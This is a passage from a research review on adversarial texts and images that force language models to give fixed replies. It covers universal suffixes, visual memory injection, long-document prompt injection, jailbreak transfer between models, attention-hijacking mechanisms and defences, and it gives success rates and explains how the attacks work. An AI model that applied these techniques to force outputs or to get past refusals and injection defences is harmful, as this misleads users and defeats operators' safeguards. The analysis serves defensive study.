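A constant reply suits some attacks but not others. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) suggests that an image that makes a model answer "unknown" to every question could protect the information in someone's photograph. But Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, point out that a user who keeps getting the same irrelevant reply will become suspicious. Their images leave most answers normal and make the model recommend a chosen product, stock or political party only when the user asks about that subject.

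These images worked on three recent open models, in some cases after more than 25 unrelated exchanges and over 10,000 tokens of conversation. An image fitted to a single prompt failed almost completely after the first exchange. Schlarmann and Hein counted a reply as a success if it contained the right keywords and no competing recommendation, so their success rates don't measure exact control. The model's reply also depends on the user's question. The experiment is evidence that one fixed image can keep its influence through a long and varied conversation, and an attacker seeking a constant reply would need that too.

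An altered image can change a model's replies substantially without letting the attacker choose what they say. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) scored 6,615 replies from four small open models. An automatic comparison of wording found that 66.4 percent differed substantially from the model's replies to the unaltered pictures, but only two contained the attacker's phrase word for word. Both came from attempts to insert a web address. In the case that Liu and Lao describe, the user had asked the model to copy out the text in a screenshot of computer code, where a web address could plausibly appear.

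Liu and Lao probably didn't match Aichberger and colleagues' perfect scores because they didn't test the image they had optimised to force the phrase. Instead, they passed it through a second system, which turned it into faint noise that they could add to ordinary photographs. The noise sometimes kept the phrase's general subject but lost its exact words, so that a model meant to ask for a "card number" wrote about an "account number". One of the four models, BLIP-2, never changed its answer, even though it was among the models for which they had optimised the original image. Liu and Lao suggest showing BLIP-2 the original image, which would reveal whether the second step had destroyed the attack or the original image had never worked on that model.

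## The argument that no fixed text works on all inputs

A single failure refutes the claim that an added text works on every input. The best text in Huang and colleagues' experiments failed on 8 of 1,000 test prompts, so it isn't strictly universal across inputs. A better search might have removed those eight failures, but according to the argument against strict universality, others would still exist because a user who tried could find words that defeat any fixed text.

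### The counter-input argument

Suppose the attacker has committed to S. The user can type any x that the application accepts, and the model reads x ⊕ S. If f(x ⊕ S) is anything other than y for even one such x, S isn't strictly universal. A strictly universal S therefore has to keep the user's text from affecting the reply at all, even though the model's internal vectors still differ from user to user.

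The user has the easier job, because the attacker needs a positive margin at every token for every input, and one negative margin on one input is enough to break the attack. A 20-token target gives the user 21 chances per input, counting the stop token. The user doesn't need a useful answer, since any output other than the target, such as "Service closed. Goodbye.", is a failure for the attacker. A user with access to the weights could reverse the attacker's search, keeping S fixed and looking for an x that makes y less likely.

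This argument doesn't prove that every S has a counter-input. A developer could train a model to reply "Service closed." whenever its input ends with a code phrase, and the phrase might then work whatever came before it. The argument must assume that, in models trained to follow requests, no text can completely stop the user's request from affecting the output. This is plausible because the model processes S and the request with the same weights, but it depends on the results of training and could be false for some models and some S.

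### Inputs that quote, forbid or imitate the added text

Suppose a security analyst finds S in a document and asks a model, "How many words are in the following string?", with S pasted at the end. The model receives x ⊕ S, where x is the analyst's question, even though no attacker is involved. If S is a strictly universal suffix, the model replies "Service closed." It would give the same reply if asked to translate S or judge whether it is malicious. This is odd but not contradictory. If the analyst instead put the question after S, a suffix that works only at the end of the input might fail.

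A user could instead write, "Never reply 'Service closed.', whatever comes next." Huang and colleagues' texts overcame a standing instruction to give only safe and legal answers, but that instruction didn't name the target. The user's prohibition should lower the target's score, but it could also help the attack by putting the target in the input, where the model can copy it.

The strongest result comes from considering a user who imitates the attacker. Suppose the attacker's text, S, forces the reply "Service closed." and another text, T, forces "Try again later.", each wherever it appears in the input. A user who knows T can include it in a message to which the attacker adds S. The model would then have to give both replies to one input, which is impossible under greedy decoding. So if users can write anything before and after the attacker's text, a model can have strictly universal texts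 for at most one target, however the model was trained.

The argument also rules out the strict form of Liang and colleagues' goal, a wrapper that forces any chosen payload in any context. If a context contains two copies of the wrapper with different payloads, they can't both force the output. This doesn't affect their measured success rates, because ordinary contexts don't contain a competing copy of the attack.

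If the attacker's text always comes last, the contradiction disappears, because the model could give the target output for whichever of the two texts is at the end. But a model can't have a strictly universal suffix for one target and a strictly universal prefix for another, because the prefix followed by the suffix would again require two different replies.

### Reachable outputs in control theory

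Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to language models. They divide the input into an imposed text x₀, which the controller can't change, and a control text u, which the controller chooses. The reachable set of x₀ contains every output that some u can produce. They call a model output controllable if every output is reachable from every imposed text:

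∀x₀ ∀y ∃u: the model outputs y.

Nobody can check this for all texts, so the paper also defines a statistical version. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y) if, for at least a share 1 − ε of the pairs, some control text of k tokens or fewer produces y.

In their experiments, the imposed texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. They searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each passage so that the model's next token would be a chosen one. The search succeeded in these shares of cases:

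| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token picked at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The second row is more impressive than the first, because only one in 75 of its targets was the token that the model would have picked anyway. For the random targets, the model's initial ranking of a token hardly predicted how long the control text had to be. A control text of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. All these rates are lower bounds, since a search can fail even when a suitable text exists.

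Bhargava and colleagues ran a separate search for every pair of passage and target, so each control text had to work for only one pair, which is why ∃u comes last in the formula. The experiments didn't test whether one text can work for every passage, which a forced-output attack requires. They are evidence that an attacker who already knows the user's input can usually force the next token.

The same results are better evidence for the counter-input argument. In these experiments, the control text came before the imposed text, as a user's prompt comes before an attacker's suffix. The user can therefore be treated as the controller and S as the imposed text. Because the attacker needs the model to output a whole sentence, the user only has to change one token of that output. On average, more than 60 of the 75 most likely tokens were reachable from a passage, and any one that differs from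 the target's would be enough.

The weakness in this comparison is that the attacker has selected S to keep the target's margins positive across many inputs, so S may resist ten hostile tokens much better than ordinary prose from Wikipedia does. A direct test would be to search for inputs that make a successful S fail. Liu et al. and Huang et al. tested their texts only on ordinary requests.

### What the self-attention bound excludes

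Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs of an attention layer are out of reach. Attention gives each token a positive number, divides these numbers by their total to get weights, and uses the weights to average one vector per token. Let g be the total of the numbers for the imposed text. Embeddings and weight matrices have limited size, so no control token can receive a number above some limit e^α or supply a vector longer than some limit c. A control text of k tokens therefore gets at most this share of the attention:

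k·e^α / (g + k·e^α).

It contributes at most c times this share to the average. The imposed text has at least the remaining share, g / (g + k·e^α).

Part of the imposed text's contribution may point at right angles to the target vector, and the control text has to cancel that part exactly. Let r be the length of that part when there is no control text. Comparing the two shares shows that cancellation is impossible if

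r > k·c·e^α / g.

With the invented values g = 20, e^α = 2 and c = 1, the right-hand side is k/10. If r is 0.8, no control text of seven tokens or fewer can produce the target. The theorem does not settle whether a longer one can.

A larger g lowers the right-hand side, which excludes more targets. (A remark in the paper's appendix has this backwards.) Long user inputs tend to have a large g, which seems to favour the user over a short S. But if the user is the controller, k is the length of the user's text, and the right-hand side grows with k, so the theorem does not guarantee that the attacker can stop a user who can keep typing.

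The theorem covers only exact vectors from a single layer, without the residual connections, the feed-forward networks or the other layers. To force a token, an attacker needs only a positive margin, which a wide range of vectors can provide. The limits e^α and c describe the worst case, so the theorem will often fail to exclude vectors that are unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues call the extension to several layers an open problem.

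### How fragile control is in practice

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests control across many starting prompts. It models a conversation as a starting prompt followed by a user's requests, and measures a property of the reply, such as its length, rather than the exact text. The reachable set of a starting prompt contains every value of the property that some sequence of requests can produce. A set of values is controllable if it is the reachable set of every starting prompt. The paper also defines a weaker version, the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting prompts.

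They estimate these sets by sampling. If a value turns up with probability at least p for a random request, then m requests all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible values, the chance of missing any of them is at most N times as large. Keeping that chance below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

For ten values, p = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, this gives 528 requests. The theorem also requires m to be at least N. The estimated controllable set contains only the values reached from every sampled starting prompt. If fewer than 90 percent of starting prompts can reach a value, the chance that 57 random starting prompts all reach it is less than 0.25 percent, ignoring errors in estimating the reachable sets.

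In one test of three small language models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B), the user asked for a story with a given level of formality and, after each attempt, told the model the story's formality score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, no model covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range from at least 90 percent of starting prompts, but SmolLM3-3B didn't.

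Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. When the user asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61 percent of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18 percent and Qwen3-4B 7 percent. But Qwen3-4B was the only one fully controllable when the user asked for an even or odd number. Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, did better than smaller ones. Image generators had trouble with the number and position of objects. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the starting prompt.

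The users in these tests could use feedback, which an attacker with a fixed text can't. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) contrast feedback, which measures what a system is doing and corrects it, with a fixed "open-loop" intervention. The attacker's text is open-loop because it is written before the user types anything. Amo Alonso and Pavone also argue that developers can't guarantee a model's behaviour through training alone, because no training procedure can list every context in advance. An attacker who fits S to 50 prompts can't list every context either.

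But the requests in *GenCtrl* were plain English, and nobody had optimised them against the models' weights. Sampling is bad at finding what such optimisation finds. If a model gives a certain reply only when the input contains one particular string of 20 tokens, no practical sample of random strings would produce that reply. The method also discards, by design, any value with a probability below p. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over to other distributions of requests, and they list adversarial inputs as a possible future use. An optimised text might therefore still force an output that their method doesn't find.

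### Outputs that no text can produce

For a few targets, an attack could be impossible simply because the target contains a token that can never have the highest score. Grivas and colleagues show that, if a model adds no separate constant to each token's score, this happens when the token's vector lies strictly inside the smallest convex shape containing the other tokens' vectors, which in two dimensions is a polygon.

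Earlier researchers had found signs of such tokens in small language models, though the effect faded as they increased the number of dimensions to 200. Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test that either finds an internal vector for which the token scores highest or proves that none exists. They applied it to 7 language models and 143 translation models and found a few unusable tokens, all in translation models. These tokens were rare and mostly noise, so an attacker would seldom need them.

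However, tokens' winning regions vary enormously in size. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* sampled 50 million random points from a box around the internal vectors that each model produces. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a single token won at 81 percent of the points, and in Llama-3.2 1B the leading token won at 38 percent. In Gemma-3 270M, no token won at more than about 0.01 percent. A region's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach, because the vectors a model produces are far from random points in a box. The first two models produce uncommon words all the time, even though most of their tokens have small regions.

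The same paper proves that a transformer with finite precision can produce only finitely many texts, however long the prompt, under an assumption about how finely it can distinguish inputs. No prompt can therefore force most sufficiently long targets. The theorem doesn't rule out forcing a single sentence, however. With the paper's estimates for Llama-3.2 1B, including its figure for rounding, it guarantees an unreachable text only at lengths above 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ tokens.

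In experiments, the limits appeared much sooner. The researchers trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond some greater length. This could limit attacks with very long payloads. However, the models may not have learned to copy strings longer than those in their training, so the result doesn't show that longer strings were unreachable.

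### What a test sample can show

If a text passes 1,000 random tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent. This is because a text that fails on a share q of prompts passes all the tests with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when q is 0.3 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and no number of tests lowers it to zero.

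By this arithmetic, the best attacks so far could have higher failure rates than the headline figures suggest. The text that failed on 8 of 1,000 prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.4 percent. For Aichberger and colleagues' image patches, 144 successes would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2 percent if the tests were independent, but counting only the 12 different requests raises that limit to about 22 percent.

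These bounds apply only to random inputs. Counter-inputs can be too rare to appear in a random sample, yet easy to find by searching. Ordinary testing of S may therefore miss them, just as ordinary testing of the model doesn't reveal S.

More careful ways of measuring rare behaviour have the same limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that draws random points from a normal distribution and converts each into a prompt by finding the nearest tokens. The measured risk is the probability of drawing a prompt that leads to a response above a chosen level of severity. A prompt that the method is very unlikely to draw adds almost nothing to this risk, however bad the response, but an attacker or a determined user can type that prompt every time.

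### The reply that ordinary inputs are enough

An attacker can reply that hardly anyone types a counter-input by accident. A person who wants a translation usually doesn't know that S is there. If S fails on one prompt in ten, nine users in ten still see the fraudulent warning. Huang and colleagues' definition of the attack already requires success only on normal prompts.

Cheng and colleagues' α offers a way to state this weaker aim precisely, with one change. Their definition lets the requests vary from one starting prompt to the next, while the attacker has to keep S fixed. For x from ordinary use, the attacker needs

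probability that f(x ⊕ S) = y is at least 1 − α.

The attacker can choose α to suit the purpose. A fraudster who reaches thousands of people can accept a large α, while someone with a single chance to make an agent run a command needs a small one.

This reply succeeds against anyone who infers from the counter-input argument that forced-output attacks don't matter. But it makes the attack's success depend on which inputs count as ordinary, and that differs between applications. For example, in a test where nobody was trying to resist the attack, Liu and colleagues' text did far worse on summarisation, which their training samples had left out, than on the other tasks.

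An application's developer can also supply a counter-input by putting a defensive text c in front of every user's message. If f(c ⊕ x ⊕ S) differs from y for nearly all ordinary x, then c protects even users who don't know about S. However, the developer usually has to choose c before seeing S, just as the attacker originally had to choose S without knowing which inputs it would have to overcome. An attacker who learns c can then search for a new S that works with c in place.

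## Why one short text can outweigh many different inputs

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the best added texts made the model output an exact sentence for more than 90 percent of the prompts not used in the search. Such a text might exploit something in the model that stays the same whatever the user types, or it might only work on the kind of prompt it was built on. Huang and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same collection, so their results alone can't rule out the second explanation.

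If the text exploits a general mechanism, its success on a new prompt should depend mostly on the text itself, whereas a text fitted to its training prompts should do worse on prompts that resemble them less. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this for jailbreaks on four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions.

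The similarity between the new question and the training question had little effect on whether the suffix worked. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of success by 1.9 at most, and by only about 1.06 on one model. The suffix's effect on the model's internal signal for refusing mattered far more. A difference of one standard deviation in that effect multiplied the odds by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Some suffixes even failed on the question they were built for but worked on others.

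This supports a general mechanism, at least for jailbreaks. But all 100 questions were ones that a model should refuse, so every suffix had to overcome the same obstacle, whereas a translation request and a sum have less in common. A search can also find texts that fit only a narrow sample of inputs, as Huang and colleagues' attempt with near-paraphrases showed. A varied sample probably helps because few texts could fit all of it without exploiting something more general.

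### How an added text can dominate attention

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. Each head scores the tokens read so far in its own way and takes its own weighted average, so different heads can attend to different tokens.

The application ends every input to a chat model with the same few template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model picks the first token of its reply from the vector at the last of these tokens. If the attacker's text dominates what the template tokens receive through attention, it can influence the start of the reply in much the same way for every user.

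Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of such an effect in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted a model's average internal vector for harmless instructions from its average for harmful ones, and called the result the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models, removing this direction from the internal vectors made refusals much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga.

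Arditi and colleagues then studied one jailbreak suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful instructions. The vector at the last position normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and it still did when they added a random suffix of the same length. With the jailbreak suffix, it looked much like the vector for a harmless request. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. They caution that they examined only one suffix on one model.

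Research on more suffixes and models supports these findings. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix pushes the vector back along the refusal direction. In three of their four models, this predicted success better than the other factors they considered. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits internal vectors into many features and reports that those responsible for refusal become much weaker in successful jailbreaks.

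*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, is the most detailed study of how the suffix leads to the reply. They worked mainly with Gemma2 2B and repeated some of the tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.1 8B. For Gemma2, they collected 1,200 suffixes, each built using a single harmful instruction, and tried them on 741 instructions. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. This range let them examine what the more universal suffixes had in common.

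Researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and cut the attention paths from the suffix to later parts of the text, one path at a time. Cutting the path to the final template tokens made nearly every jailbreak fail, while cutting the path to the opening words of the reply did so only occasionally. The suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening, because cutting the path to the template tokens still stopped most of the jailbreaks when the researchers wrote that opening themselves.

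They also tried the reverse on 300 failed attacks, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from a successful attack on the same instruction. This change alone made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that an attention layer's output at the last template token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. If c is the suffix's part of the sum and t is the total, the suffix's dominance is

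(c · t) / (t · t).

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, −1), the user's instruction contributes (1, 1) and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the instruction has 0.25. The dominance scores of all the parts always add up to 1.

The jailbreak suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other texts of similar length, including random words, instructions about style and handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the harmful instruction contributed very little at the last template token. More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma2, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20, and on Qwen2.5 it reached 0.62 at layer 21. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) These moderate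 correlations leave much of the variation in universality unexplained.

The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had refused. Even in those cases, suffixes that worked widely on other instructions were more dominant, which suggests that dominance is not just a by-product of success.

Weakening the mechanism also weakened the attacks. The researchers picked out the strongest 1 percent of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength, without telling the model which tokens came from the attacker. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

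| Model | Successful jailbreaks before | After | MMLU score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The starting rates are equal because the researchers chose a mixture of prompts in which 60 percent succeeded. Success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, while the models lost little knowledge. This is good evidence that these suffixes depend on a few strong links, but weaker evidence for a lasting defence, because the suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models and an attacker could search again against the modified ones.

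### An earlier explanation based on geometry

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues proposed in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) that an added text acts like a vector located among the vectors of the sentences it was built to produce. The text looks like gibberish to a person, but under this proposal the model would continue it as if it were a meaningful passage on the same subject as those sentences.

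They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors in GPT-2's final layer, then used a program to reduce these averages from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. A text built to produce offensive sentences ended up closer to offensive sentences than to unrelated ones, even when the search for that text hadn't used those offensive sentences. Texts built to produce claims against vaccination or for a flat Earth also ended up near sentences on those subjects, but from both sides of the argument, and GPT-2 sometimes argued for the side opposite to the intended one.

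So geometry might explain how a text fixes the subject of a reply, but not how it could fix the wording. Even the result about subjects is less surprising than it sounds, because all three texts contained words from their subjects. Subhash and colleagues also warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture.

They also expected the added text to draw a disproportionate share of attention, but found no conclusive evidence of this in DistilBERT, a small model they used to classify reviews. Ben-Tov and colleagues did find unusual dominance, but they studied chat models and measured the vectors that an attention head averages as well as the attention weights, so the two results don't contradict each other. Dominance can also vary between suffixes. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) found one suffix that largely determined Llama-2 7B's internal state for the whole input, and another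 that left the state determined mainly by the user's prompt.

### What changes when the reply is fixed

Most of this evidence concerns jailbreaks, in which the reply depends on the request, so applying it to forced-output attacks is an inference. A jailbreak has to prevent a refusal while leaving the model able to use the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the instruction contributed almost nothing at the last template token, but the model still carried it out. The model must have obtained the request in some other way, probably by attending to it directly while writing the reply.

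If an added text dominates the template tokens, that could explain how it forces the first token of the attacker's fixed sentence. But it doesn't explain how the margin stays positive at every later token, where the model can still go back to answering the request.

The model may also need to attend to the added text again as it generates the output. In a jailbreak, the request supplies most of the content, which would explain why the direct path from the suffix to the start of the reply was rarely essential. In a forced-output attack, the content has to come from the added text or the model's weights. If the added text contains a payload, the direct path is the obvious way to copy it.

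Researchers could test this by making the same cuts in one of Huang and colleagues' successful attacks. If cutting the path to the template tokens restored the normal answer, forced outputs would begin by the same mechanism as jailbreaks. If cutting the path to the reply made the target sentence go wrong partway through, the rest of the sentence would depend on the model continuing to use the added text.

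### How much attention a short text can get

A short text should have more trouble dominating attention in a long input, because all the weights add up to 1. Suppose a head's scores lie between −B and B, and the input contains k added tokens and n others. The added tokens get the most attention when each of them scores B and all the others score −B. Since a token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, their share is then

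k·e^B / (k·e^B + n·e^(−B)) = k / (k + n·e^(−2B)).

They can't get more than this. For k = 20 and B = 4, the maximum is about 98 percent at n = 1,000 and about 6 percent at n = 1,000,000.

The result depends heavily on the spread of the scores, which is 2B. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured it by giving two Gemma models a file of about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average spread across heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. The widest was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. For 20 added tokens, the maximum shares are:

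| Other tokens | Spread of 5.7 | Spread of 8 | Spread of 14.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 6% | 98% |

In an average head, a short text loses most of the attention it could get when the context reaches around 10,000 tokens, but in the head with a spread of 14.8, the text could keep nearly all of that attention at a million tokens. The measurements also come from ordinary code, so an attacker's search might find tokens that produce a wider spread.

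Veličković and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, the attention scores in every head stay within limits that don't depend on the input's length, so attention must eventually spread out as the input grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but spread out as they added more items.

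However, dilution can require a very long input, because the score advantage needed to prevent it grows slowly. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that this advantage grows with the logarithm of the input's length. To keep half of a head's attention, 20 tokens need to score about 3.9 above all the others in an input of 1,000 tokens, and about 10.8 above them in an input of 1,000,000 tokens.

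The same paper analyses another way of turning scores into weights, which gives zero weight to tokens that score too far below the best ones. Extra low-scoring text then causes no dilution. In one version, 20 tokens that all scored 0.05 above the rest would receive all the attention in an input of any length. A design meant to help models find one relevant passage in a long document could therefore also help a short attack.

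The bound applies to one head, so it doesn't determine what a whole model does. A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a token with a small weight and a long vector can still contribute a lot. Tokens after the added text can also pick up information from it and pass it on in later layers. To change the reply, the attacker only has to make the target's margin positive, and a small contribution may be enough. But a text could get 98 percent of a head's attention and still fail to produce the target.

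A long document dilutes the user's request as well as the attack text. If each has 20 tokens, the ratio between their shares of attention depends only on their attention scores. Adding 100,000 tokens of neutral text reduces both shares but leaves the ratio unchanged if the scores stay the same. Dilution would weaken the attack only if the other text favoured a different reply, or if the model gave a default reply when neither instruction stood out.

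### Tests on long inputs

The texts in *FlipJev* made up about 0.5 percent of a full scientific paper or court decision but reversed the model's answer on at least half of those documents. Altered versions of the texts reversed at most 4 percent of answers across all nine datasets. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B on inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. For each of four tasks, they put one optimised string in front of the attacker's instruction and reused it across documents. The attack succeeded on 71 percent of emails, 87 percent of code changes and all the research papers and résumés. To succeed, it had to force a decision or insertion, such as a high rating for a paper or a link in a summary, but the rest of the reply could vary.

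The attacker's text can work better in one place than another. When the model reviewed code, moving a handwritten attack from the first line to the last raised its success rate from 53 to 87 percent, but for résumés the position made no difference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models often attend mostly to recent text in long inputs unless an earlier cue is very obvious, which would favour an attack near the end. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory, found that attacks on Kimi-K2.6 worked much better inside a document than before or after it, especially towards the beginning or middle. In GPT-5.5, position had only a modest effect.

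*LongPIBench* also includes a direct test of length. The model had to review a research paper, and the attacker's text demanded a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9. The researchers kept the attack and changed how much of the paper the model received. One of the defences, PromptLocate, tries to find and remove the attacker's text. Another, MetaSecAlign 8B, is a version of the same Llama model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in documents. The attack's success rates were:

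| Text given to the model | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The last row may contain a mistake, because its figures equal the averages over all four tasks in the benchmark. In the separate results for reviews of full papers, the attack's success rate was 100 percent without a defence, 56 percent with PromptLocate and 100 percent with MetaSecAlign. Success rises with length in both sets of figures, although the increase without a defence is small enough to be chance.

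The test therefore gives no evidence that longer documents protect the undefended model. This doesn't conflict with the theory, because the documents were too short for the bound to restrict heads with a wide spread of scores much, and shorter than the lengths at which every head must lose its focus.

The defences, by contrast, got much worse as the document grew. Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or change the relative positions of the trusted and injected instructions. They say their experiments can't distinguish these explanations, and that doing so would require measuring attention or internal vectors.

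## Whether the results hold for newer and better defended models

Most of the exact forced replies described so far came from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attacked by people who could read the weights. The leading models of late 2026 are larger, their developers usually keep the weights secret, and many of them reason before answering. None of the tests on such models described below measures how often a single added text forces an exact output across many inputs. They provide indirect evidence about how attacks transfer between models, how often large models follow injected instructions, and how much defences help.

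### Transfer between models

An attacker without a closed model's weights could build a string on an open model and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that some of their jailbreak suffixes did, and many people came to see such strings as universal across models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They built 20-token strings with the same search as Zou and colleagues, on the same groups of models, then measured how much each string raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered. On Gemma 7B, Llama-2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. Strings built on either Llama-2 7B or Llama-2 13B didn't even work on the other.

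The resistant models had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search seldom finds transferable strings, not that none exist. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they warn that developers of closed models may have blocked known strings without announcing it.

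Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't reliably predict resistance to forced outputs. Llama-2 7B was one of the hardest models to jailbreak in these tests, yet Huang and colleagues' fixed texts forced exact sentences from it on 90.9 percent of prompts. Their texts were more than six times as long as the jailbreak texts, which may account for some of the difference.

Later work looked for the reason why some attacks transfer and others don't. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. To compare two models, they took each model's internal vectors for 10,000 harmless prompts and listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. If the two models' lists share s neighbours on average, the models' similarity is

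s / (200 − s).

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No pair of very similar models had a low prediction score, and the pattern was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The score measures how well strength on one model separates the prompts that succeed on the other from those that fail, so a high score doesn't mean most jailbreaks transfer.

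Angell and colleagues then made Qwen-2.5 14B more like Gemma-2 27B by training it on Gemma's answers to harmless instructions. The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to about 59. Jailbreaks built on the retrained Qwen model worked better on Gemma, and the same happened with two other pairs of models. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, although imitation training also changes other things about a model.

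Shared representations might help one text override the user's request on several models. But an exact reply also requires each target token to score higher than every alternative, and two models can represent a prompt similarly but continue it in different words. Liang and colleagues' copying strings lost much of their exact-match success when moved to another model, even one in the same series.

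Attacks that work on a robust agent tend to transfer to other models more often than attacks that work on a weaker one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models in 82.5 percent of cases on average, compared with 39.1 percent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found a stronger version of this pattern in a public contest, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 large models to take harmful actions by planting text in emails, files and web pages. The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44 and 81 percent worked on each of the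 others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5.

This pattern disadvantages an attacker who has only an open model to practise on, because open models were generally among the easier ones to attack. The transfer rates may also be too high, because contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. One family of 63 nearly identical texts did work in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but these texts resemble a wrapper with a replaceable payload more than a single fixed text.

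### Tests on larger and closed models

The nearest thing to a forced-output test on large models asks for a single word. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, took 208 user requests that came with a document and planted an instruction in each document to print one fixed word. They tried six versions of the attack on each request and counted a success if any of them made the reply begin with that word. In a second test, each of about 9,100 requests came with a different planted instruction. There, a success was a telltale word anywhere in the reply, chosen because it almost never appears unless the model follows the instruction. Meta-SecAlign is the defence they were testing:

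| Model | Reply begins with the fixed word | Reply contains the telltale word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, undefended | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, undefended | 100% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with Meta-SecAlign | 0% | 6.4% |
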